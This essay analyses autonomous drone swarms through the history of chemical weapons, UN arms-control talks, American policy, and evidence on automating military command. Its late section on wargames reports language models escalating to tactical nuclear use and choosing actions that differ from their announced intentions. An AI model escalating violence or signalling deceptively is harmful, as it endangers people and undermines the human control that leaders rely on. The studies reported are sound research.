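| War | Who used gas in battle | Could the victim reply in kind? | What followed |
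|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | Both sides | Yes, within months | Gas did not decide the war |
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy | No | Italy won, and probably would have without gas |
| China, 1937–45 | Japan | Hardly | Local gains, but no victory |
| Europe, 1939–45 | Nobody on a large scale | Yes | The war went on without gas |
| Iran–Iraq War, 1980–88 | Iraq | Not on a comparable scale | Gas helped Iraq stop and then push back Iranian forces |
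| Gulf War, 1991 | Nobody | The United States had nuclear weapons | The coalition attacked despite Iraq's arsenal |
| Syria, from 2013 | Mainly the government | No | Gains against rebels, but air strikes from abroad |

Outside the First World War, armies used gas on enemies who could not retaliate with gas, which supports the first explanation. But those enemies usually lacked masks too, so gas was also more effective against them. With so few cases, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

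Even if fear of retaliation kept gas off the battlefield, it did not prevent the war. Germany invaded France in 1940 and the Soviet Union in 1941, although both countries had chemical weapons. If swarms followed this pattern, owning one would deter an enemy from using its own swarm but not from invading.

### Iraq and Syria

Iraq began using mustard gas on a large scale in 1983 and later added nerve agents, mostly to stop massed attacks by Iranian infantry. The CIA estimated in 1991 that Iran had suffered more than 50,000 casualties from these weapons. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed up to 5,000 people.

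That spring provides the best case for chemical weapons as a means of coercion. Iraq was firing missiles at Tehran, and although they carried only ordinary explosives, perhaps a quarter of the city's people left, partly because they feared that the next ones would carry gas. Iran accepted a ceasefire in July. But Iran had also begun to lose on the ground, its economy was exhausted, and it had fought the US Navy in April. In Pape's terms, Iraq was using both punishment and denial.

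Iraq's chemical weapons did not stop an American-led coalition from attacking it in 1991. Iraq did not use them in the war, after President George H. W. Bush had warned of the "strongest possible response" without saying what that meant. In *The Commitment Trap*, Sagan argued that the risks of this policy, which leaves open a nuclear response to chemical or biological attack, outweigh its benefits. A president who has made such a threat may feel obliged to carry it out to protect the country's reputation. Nuclear powers would accept the same risk if they made the same threat to deter swarm attacks.

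Syria built up its chemical weapons partly to offset Israel's military strength, but Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 anyway. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American estimate. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to join the ban on chemical weapons and give up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. After further gas attacks, the United States struck Syria in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. Ordinary bombs and shells had killed far more Syrians without provoking such strikes, so these governments were reacting to the type of weapon more than to the number of deaths.

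Syria's chemical arsenal even gave outsiders a reason to intervene. In the 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, more respondents supported military involvement if Syria lost control of its stockpile (70 percent) than if it gassed its people.

Gas helped the Syrian government against people who could not retaliate. In April 2018, the last rebels in the town of Douma agreed to leave within about a day of a chlorine attack that international investigators found had killed 43 people, although the army had already surrounded the rebels. The foreign strikes that followed were too limited to threaten the government's survival. If Syria's arsenal ever stopped a neighbour from planning an invasion, historians may have no record of it. The known cases therefore make chemical weapons look somewhat less effective as a deterrent than they were.

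### Is there a poor man's atomic bomb?

In 1988 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then speaker of Iran's parliament, called chemical and biological weapons the poor man's atomic bomb. The phrase implies that a state unable to build nuclear weapons can get much of the same protection more cheaply. People now make a similar argument for swarms.

*Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (Horowitz and Narang, 2014) tests whether nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are substitutes, so that a state with one type has less interest in another, or complements, so that states tend to want them together. Horowitz and Narang collected new data on which countries had pursued or possessed chemical and biological weapons over time, and tested statistically whether seeking or owning one type predicted interest in the others.

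They found that the weapons are generally complements while states are pursuing them, meaning that a state seeking one type was more likely to seek another. Once states had nuclear weapons, however, they lost interest in the other types, and some gave those up.

Rafsanjani's phrase is therefore only partly right. Nuclear weapons seem able to replace chemical ones, but chemical weapons don't seem to satisfy a government that wants nuclear ones. If swarms follow the same pattern, states that build them as a deterrent will often be seeking nuclear weapons too, and existing nuclear powers will want swarms least, as Choussat also expects.

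This evidence is indirect. A state with a dangerous neighbour might seek every weapon it can get, in which case pursuing one doesn't cause it to pursue another. The study also measures what governments wanted, and a government can be wrong about what will deter its enemies. Critics have since argued that the dataset overstates the threat. Secret programmes are hard to count, and many allegations about them come from rival governments.

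### Choussat's case for swarms

Choussat accepts that chemical weapons are poor deterrents but thinks swarms would be better ones. Gas causes extreme fear, he argues, but it is hard to spread widely enough to threaten a whole city, so a country that uses it risks extreme retaliation without being able to do enough harm to deter it. Biological weapons could spread too far, even back to the country that used them, and they act too slowly and invisibly to have an immediate effect. He expects that a massive swarm could "reliably besiege an entire city" and stay within it.

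"Reliably" is the weakest part of this claim. By the earlier estimates, besieging a city would take hundreds of thousands of drones, all running software that nobody has tested at that scale. Gas is also unpredictable, but its owner can be sure that it is poisonous.

The argument also depends on what the owner can control. A swarm might stay inside a chosen city, which gas may not, but an indiscriminate swarm does not spare civilians there. To use a siege for bargaining, the owner also has to be able to end it. An autonomous drone with no radio link is hard to jam, but it can't receive an order to stop. Its owner could set limits before launch, but couldn't offer to change them afterward in return for a concession. Relying more on autonomy to get past jamming therefore makes a swarm less useful for bargaining.

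### Would control make the threat more credible?

An owner should be more willing to use a weapon it can control, which raises w, the chance of retaliation in the last section's inequality. But this matters least in the case Choussat has in mind, where a regime expects an invasion to destroy it. Such a regime may well use anything it has, including gas that could drift over its own towns, so its threat is already credible and a more controllable weapon adds little.

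Control matters more in a limited dispute, where a government might reject gas as too unpredictable but think it could manage a swarm. There, control may lead to more use rather than better deterrence, because a government can control its drones and still misjudge how the enemy will respond. Suppose a government would gain 10 from an attack but lose 200 if the victim retaliated severely. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of such retaliation is below 5 percent. If the true chance is 10 percent, the government would lose 10 on average and should hold back. But it will attack if it believes that keeping the swarm inside one city has cut the chance to 4 percent.

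Whether a swarm attack would provoke the same retaliation as a gas attack depends partly on stigma. If governments came to see swarms as they see gas, even a small attack could provoke air strikes, as a small gas attack did in Syria. If they saw swarms as ordinary weapons, their response would depend more on the number of deaths. A small attack might then go unpunished, but a swarm attack on a besieged city would kill many more people than any gas attack in Syria did. Choussat's argument seems to depend on swarms being as frightening as gas without provoking the same anger.

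He could reply that greater destruction also gives the victim more to fear. Syria could not threaten Washington after a gas attack, but a state with enough drones left to attack a second city might deter its victim from retaliating. This could work between neighbours of similar strength, but it would work less well against a superpower thousands of kilometres away, beyond the range of small drones launched from home.

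### Could governments copy the chemical ban?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans both the possession and use of chemical weapons. In 2023, inspectors confirmed that all the stockpiles declared by its 193 members, about 72,000 tonnes, had been destroyed. Kallenborn calls the controls on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the most successful arms control efforts ever, and suggests them as a model for swarms. He contrasts them with the landmine treaty, which 32 states, including China, Russia and the United States, had not joined when he wrote in 2020.

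He may have reversed cause and effect. The great powers could give up gas fairly easily because it had little value against protected troops and they had nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. They have kept the weapons they find useful. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. Governments would probably resist a broad ban on drones even more strongly, because drones are now more useful than landmines.

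Verification would also be harder for swarms. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them. Members declare production above set amounts, and inspectors visit the plants, check the records and can take samples. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if somebody intends it as one, so the convention allows chlorine for water treatment but bans it in bombs. A member can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

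The Chemical Weapons Convention has always covered chemicals with civilian uses, so dual use alone doesn't make a ban impossible. But no army may keep even one sarin shell, so inspectors who find one have proved a violation. A treaty on indiscriminate swarms would have to allow armies hundreds of thousands of armed drones and prohibit only some of the ways their software can choose targets. An inspector could count the drones and still not know whether they broke the treaty. Engineers could also change the code minutes after the visit, as Altmann and Sauer warned.

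Choussat adds that governments have no clear point at which to intervene in drone production. Sanctions have failed to keep ordinary computer chips out of Russian weapons, and Russia and China have been willing to help allies with military designs. Inspectors track chemicals by weight, but no authority could track software that way because anyone with a copy can make another.

Kallenborn gives the example of a treaty limiting swarms to 1,000 drones. He admits that an enemy might build a swarm of 999, but argues that armies would still find this easier to plan for than one of 10,000. However, a software update could combine ten groups of 999 into a single swarm. A limit on the total number of small armed drones would work better because inspectors could at least count them, but no country that has watched the war in Ukraine is likely to accept a low limit.

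A simpler treaty could follow the Geneva Protocol and ban the use of such weapons without requiring inspections of stockpiles. This would add little to existing legal obligations, since international law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. But it might help create the stigma that drones lack and give other governments clearer grounds for punishing an attacker. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop Syria from using gas after it joined, but it gave international investigators a legal basis for identifying who had used it.

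### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members and separate protocols for weapons such as blinding lasers. In July 2026 Choussat complained that the UN had not dealt with basic questions such as the definition of autonomy. This was somewhat unfair, because the expert group already had a provisional definition. The group's final report in September also affirmed the need for meaningful human control, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. Campaigners objected that the report did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people directly.

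Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries backed a resolution at the UN on 29 October, shortly after a Peruvian ambassador proposed negotiations on a draft protocol by 2028. The vote suggested wide support for going further, but CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026). The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*,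 2026). The expert group will work on an "instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

The draft's wording became weaker overnight, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, it still called on members to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the result, but news agencies also describe a weakened compromise.

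Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a significant step after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws told Farge that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

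In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer explained some of the difficulty of regulating autonomous weapons. He argued that a duty to keep meaningful human control requires new diplomatic language, and that armed forces are reluctant to give up autonomy while arms control in general is in decline. Software can add autonomy to almost any weapon, whereas a blinding laser is a particular device. Sauer still thought that regulation was feasible and that the risks of going without it outweighed the military benefits.

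### A ban on weapons that target people

Scharre told Rodriguez that a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic because their military value is too high. He thought governments might agree to ban only those that target people, not tanks or ships, because weapons that target people are less useful to armies and more repugnant. The ICRC has asked for a similar ban as part of a wider set of rules. Its *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024) urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons".

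A ban of this kind would suit indiscriminate swarms well. It would cover the weapon Choussat describes but not missile defences or anti-ship drones, so major powers could accept it without giving up the systems they value most. They would also lose a legitimate reason to develop software for hunting people, and that software might otherwise reach their allies.

The war in Ukraine makes it harder to accept Scharre's view that the weapons he hoped to ban are less useful militarily, because they may be the ones armies at war want most. According to Ukrainian figures, drones now cause most of the serious Russian casualties. Human pilots guide most of the small drones, and the ban would still allow that. But an army short of pilots, or whose radio links keep failing, would have a strong reason to want drones that hunt infantry by themselves.

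A treaty banning swarms that target people would also be easy to evade. A drone that attacks trucks will kill their drivers, and a software update could enable it to attack people on foot. A regime that wanted a swarm to ensure its survival would probably not sign the treaty, just as North Korea has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Choussat thinks efforts to stop such weapons from spreading can work only before the threat is realised. The chemical weapons ban is a counterexample, because it came into force eight decades after the gas attacks at Ypres, when several countries had large stocks. But by then the United States and Russia both wanted to get rid of theirs, whereas in November 2026 neither would accept even a mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons. States that favour a ban could write one outside the CCW, as others did with landmines in 1997, but the countries with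 the most drones could then stay out.

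## Testing whether armed forces are automating command

An army can own autonomous weapons without having begun to automate command, because choosing individual targets doesn't count as command here. Better evidence comes from the steps between the general who orders an attack and the drone that carries it out.

### Five signs to look for

An assessor can look for five signs, which run roughly from the least command passing to software to the most.

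1. Machines choose targets. Once launched, a weapon decides what to hit without asking anyone.
2. Machines coordinate groups. Software divides the targets and routes among several weapons.
3. One operator supervises more weapons than a person can follow.
4. Commanders delegate authority in advance. They approve a kind of target, an area and a period, and machines act within those limits.
5. Machines decide to start or stop an attack.

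Software that coordinates groups of weapons takes over work that junior officers do. An attack that begins unless somebody objects within a set time belongs at the top of the scale of command automation, because nobody has ordered it.

Whether an operator can really supervise a group of weapons is partly a matter of arithmetic:

Time per decision = length of the attack × number of operators ÷ number of decisions

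If 1,000 drones reach their targets within ten minutes and one person has to approve every strike, that person has 0.6 seconds for each. Allowing 20 seconds per strike would require 34 operators. An armed force that assigns one operator to a group this size is letting machines choose the targets, even if its rules require a person to approve each strike.

The important details of delegated authority are how large an area it covers, how long it lasts, how broad a class of targets it allows, and whether anyone can withdraw it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, they may attack vehicles that no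 commander had in mind.

The signs don't have to appear in order. A warship's crew delegates authority to its automatic missile defence in advance, but the system isn't a swarm, and an incoming missile is among the easiest targets to recognise.

A weapon's capabilities are also a poor guide to what its owner allows it to do. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can find targets and hunt in coordinated teams under a single operator. Anduril's marketing describes an operator who supervises and can step in, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator must still approve each attack. So an assessor needs to see orders and training manuals, which armed forces seldom publish, as well as brochures.

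### What armed forces have used, and what they have only shown

Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars and attacks them without an operator. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence reports that it can use AI to find and attack targets without a radio link, but this describes what the drone can do more than what it did in any particular attack. The evidence on Turkey's Kargu-2 drone is weaker still. A 2021 UN report described its use without a data link against retreating forces in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously.

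Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for the think tank CSIS that software that takes over at the end of a flight raised the hit rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The pilot still picks the target. According to Just Security, operators in Operation Spiderweb likewise selected the final groups of targets on their screens, though the drones could correct their own course if the link failed. Swarmer's software goes further by coordinating small groups of drones.

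Reports from Israel's war in Gaza suggest that human supervision of targeting can become largely a formality. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 interviewed six intelligence officers, who said that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using such a list and said its software only helps analysts, who must check each target themselves. If the officers were right, people formally commanded the attacks but software largely chose the targets, and this did not require a swarm or even an autonomous weapon.

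The evidence from China comes from demonstrations, because its forces have not fought a major war since 1979. The state-owned company CETC flew 119 small drones together in 2017 and 200 in 2018. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a military test and said that one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. Nobody can follow 200 drones at once, so the test would meet the third sign, but outsiders can learn little from it about how the drones would cope with an enemy or what the soldier could approve in a war.

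In 2024 a team at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University also described something closer to a machine commander, a program that plays a senior commander in computer war games. It ran only in simulations. Chinese military experts write about AI with less confidence than the demonstrations suggest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read 59 of their journal articles for a 2024 study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, and found many doubts about whether AI was trustworthy and whether China's military data and networks were good enough for it.

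| Country | In service or used in combat | Only in tests, simulations or disputed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Air defences that can fire on authority delegated in advance | Teams of drones under one operator |
| China | No known combat use | One soldier with more than 200 drones; a program that plays the commander in war games |
| Russia | V2U, which reportedly chooses its own targets | Perimeter, which would have passed launch authority to duty officers |
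| Ukraine | Software that coordinates up to eight drones against a target a person sets | Coordinated groups of 25 |
| Israel | Harpy, which attacks radars by itself; a small swarm in 2021 | Officers approving strikes on people in seconds |

No country in the table is known to let a machine decide to start an attack. Outside air defence, most of the combat examples are at the bottom of the scale.

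### American rules in late 2026

The United States publishes more of its policy than the others do. Its main document, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, first issued in 2012), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts from this approval supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers.

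Horowitz (2025), who had run the Pentagon office that dealt with the policy, pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. Many officials believe it does. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon said in June 2026 that a human operator had always been in the loop. That can be true, since practice can be stricter than the rules, but a commander can change a practice much faster than a government can change a directive.

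Outsiders can't check that practice very well. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. According to Just Security, there is no known report that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no known official statement that it hasn't.

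On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but it also says AI must respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could endanger American and allied troops, which is the old worry about friendly fire. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risk if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their own judgement. The deadline passed in early September without any public report of a new version, although the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it.

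A different Pentagon document may come closer to the top of the scale. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) relays a Western news report on a revised American doctrine for choosing targets. People initiate actions under the present rules, but the doctrine reportedly foresees a move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control, because future wars may be too fast for people and rivals may succeed with AI. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making American forces look reckless, so this account needs checking against the doctrine. "Under human control" could mean anything from approving every action to watching a screen.

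Congress has tried to make the rules more exact. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, manual fail-safes, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The records and the database would be most useful to an assessor because they would show whether operators ever overrule the machines.

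The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its sponsors were not trying to stop automation. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. A practical problem is that the Senate bill relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### A new command and its budget

Two American organisations are called Autonomous Warfare Command, and neither puts a machine in command. U.S. Southern Command's *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced the first on 21 April, for operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its stated purposes include disrupting drug cartels and responding to natural disasters.

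The second, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, is for the whole military, as *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports. He said the lesson of Ukraine was that an armed force needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. The new command would link purchasing with operations so that soldiers and engineers could change equipment quickly. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component.

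The command doesn't fully exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin working. Its approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces "while winning the cost exchange". That goal concerns relative costs, as in the earlier comparison between interceptors and Shaheds, and has little to do with threatening cities.

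Spending figures are harder to interpret. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which had their own section for the first time. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request, but besides drones and counter-drone technology, that increase also covers munitions, shipbuilding, missile defence and much else. Neither figure separates swarms from drones that a person flies.

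Large purchases are also weak evidence of automation. In late 2025 the Pentagon began the Drone Dominance programme, with about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones over roughly two years. That approaches the earlier estimate of how many drones it might take to kill 100,000 people in a city. But these drones are meant for ordinary infantry units to fly. An assessor would have to track the software contracts and the number of operators per drone to learn whether they are becoming a swarm.

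### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over who may limit the military use of AI. On 9 January Hegseth required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's response in February and March included labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company challenged in court. Liang calls the response unprecedented coercion of a major American technology firm.

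Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to operate weapons without human involvement, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in this way, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful missions it carried out. If both meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should set the limits than about any weapon then planned. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that the United States was about to let AI operate weapons without human involvement.

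A contract that forbids fully autonomous weapons is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows them after review. But the June memorandum required agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. American limits on automating command will now have to come mostly from the government's own rules.

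According to press reports repeated by Sputnik, American planners have already used an AI tool, the Maven Smart System running on Claude, to select targets in Iran. The software helped the planners and was not part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system. Whatever its legal merits, that approach is useful to an assessor, because software could do most of a headquarters' work even while every drone still had a pilot.

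### Pledges to keep people in charge

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month Congress used the annual defence act to make it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made comparable commitments together in 2022, but Russia has not joined them.

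Governments gave up little by making these promises, because no nuclear power was openly planning to give the decision to a machine. China and the United States also didn't agree on any way to verify them. Trump's June memorandum replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and its associated guidance, which had forbidden agencies to remove people from the steps critical to a president's nuclear decision. The statement of policy in the defence act still applies, because a president can't repeal a statute by memorandum. The Senate committee's bill would go further and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

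No similar pledge covers swarms. The nuclear pledges apply only to nuclear weapons, so they don't cover a swarm even if it could kill as many people as a small nuclear bomb. Since 2023 the United States has led a voluntary Political Declaration on military AI, which asks states to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The UN talks will not produce binding rules before 2028, if they do at all.

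A 2022 Chinese paper for the UN talks comes closest to describing the weapon at issue. It lists five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, works without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. An indiscriminate swarm that cannot be recalled would have at least four of these. But if a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a developer could escape the definition by adding an off switch or freezing the software before launch.

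A pledge that only people may order the release of a large swarm against a populated area would be narrower than a ban on autonomous targeting. It might also be easier for the major powers to accept, because a faster decision adds little to an attack on a city's population. They would still have no good way to verify that others were keeping the pledge.

### What happens when machines play the leaders

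Governments are unlikely to publish a real case of a machine starting a war, so researchers use games. The older games have human players. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at the research institute RAND ran a war game set in a future East Asia, with the United States and its allies facing China. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces.

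They changed those settings partly to signal resolve, much as a government might put its troops on alert. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also thought that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, probably because putting people at risk shows commitment. One game can't show how often any of this would happen, and players who lose nothing may take risks that a government wouldn't. But the game does suggest that leaders may automate to frighten the other side as well as to gain speed.

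More recent experiments put language models in the leaders' place. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated at times, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and their escalation was hard to predict. In 2025 Jensen and colleagues at CSIS gave seven models questions based on 400 foreign-policy scenarios and collected more than 60,000 answers. Some models, such as Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B, recommended escalation much more often than others, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. So an armed force that bought a model for advice would also get the model's tendency towards caution or aggression, perhaps without knowing which. In the CSIS study, however, the models answered separate questions, and no opponent responded to their choices.

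In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London added an opponent by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

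At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. No model surrendered or fully gave way to its opponent, although some reduced the level of violence. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a deadline. This matters for command because a model that seems cautious in testing might behave differently when time is running out.

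The 95 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 21 games, 20 of which fit the result. If the games were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 to almost 100 percent, but the same three models played every game, so they were not really independent. The design may also have encouraged nuclear use by offering many nuclear options in a crisis between nuclear powers, and the models responded only to a game described in text. These models were older than the best models of late 2026, which may behave better or worse.

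Testing whether machines are more aggressive than people requires putting both in the same scenario. Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with language models that simulated such teams in a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models differed from the experts in individual choices and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome. The discussions that the models simulated among players were oddly harmonious, so a simulated staff may lack the objections that people on a real staff would raise.

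Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little were more likely to trust it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. Most participants were not soldiers, but the result resembles what happened with the Patriot crews in 2003. It suggests that brief training could make an operator worse at catching an AI system's mistakes.

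The model simulations test how AI would behave if put in command. They can't show whether armed forces would put it there, which depends on generals, politicians and what their enemies do. None of them tested an indiscriminate swarm. RAND's game is the closest test of whether armed forces would automate command, because its human players chose how much authority to delegate to machines.

### What is driving the automation

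If armed forces are automating to cope with ordinary battle, we would expect them to automate first where time is short, radio links fail or operators are scarce, and to use the machines mostly against soldiers and equipment. If they want an advantage like that of WMD, we would expect large stocks of drones built to hunt people, arrangements to release them without an order, and leaders who advertise the threat.

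Almost everything known about the five countries is consistent with automation for ordinary battle. Armed forces automate to cope with fast missiles, jamming, too few operators and more data than analysts can read. Hegseth gave adaptation and cost as his reasons for the new command. Even the reported change in targeting doctrine refers to speed and rivals' progress. None of these reasons depends on killing large numbers of civilians.

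The evidence comes from the five most closely watched countries and leaves out the most likely owner of an indiscriminate swarm, which is still a frightened regime without nuclear weapons. Such a regime would have every reason to hide how it planned to release a swarm. The useful signs would be unusual, including large stocks of antipersonnel drones with few trained pilots, storage close to a rival's cities, and standing orders that take effect if the leadership is killed.

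Armed forces could also develop most of the parts of an indiscriminate swarm unintentionally, through ordinary warfare. Software that coordinates thousands of drones against an invading army would need to distinguish between targets much less carefully to attack a city, and a government could make that change without buying new drones. Its officers would by then be used to approving an area and a time instead of a target. They would still have to give the order, but fewer people would be able to refuse it.
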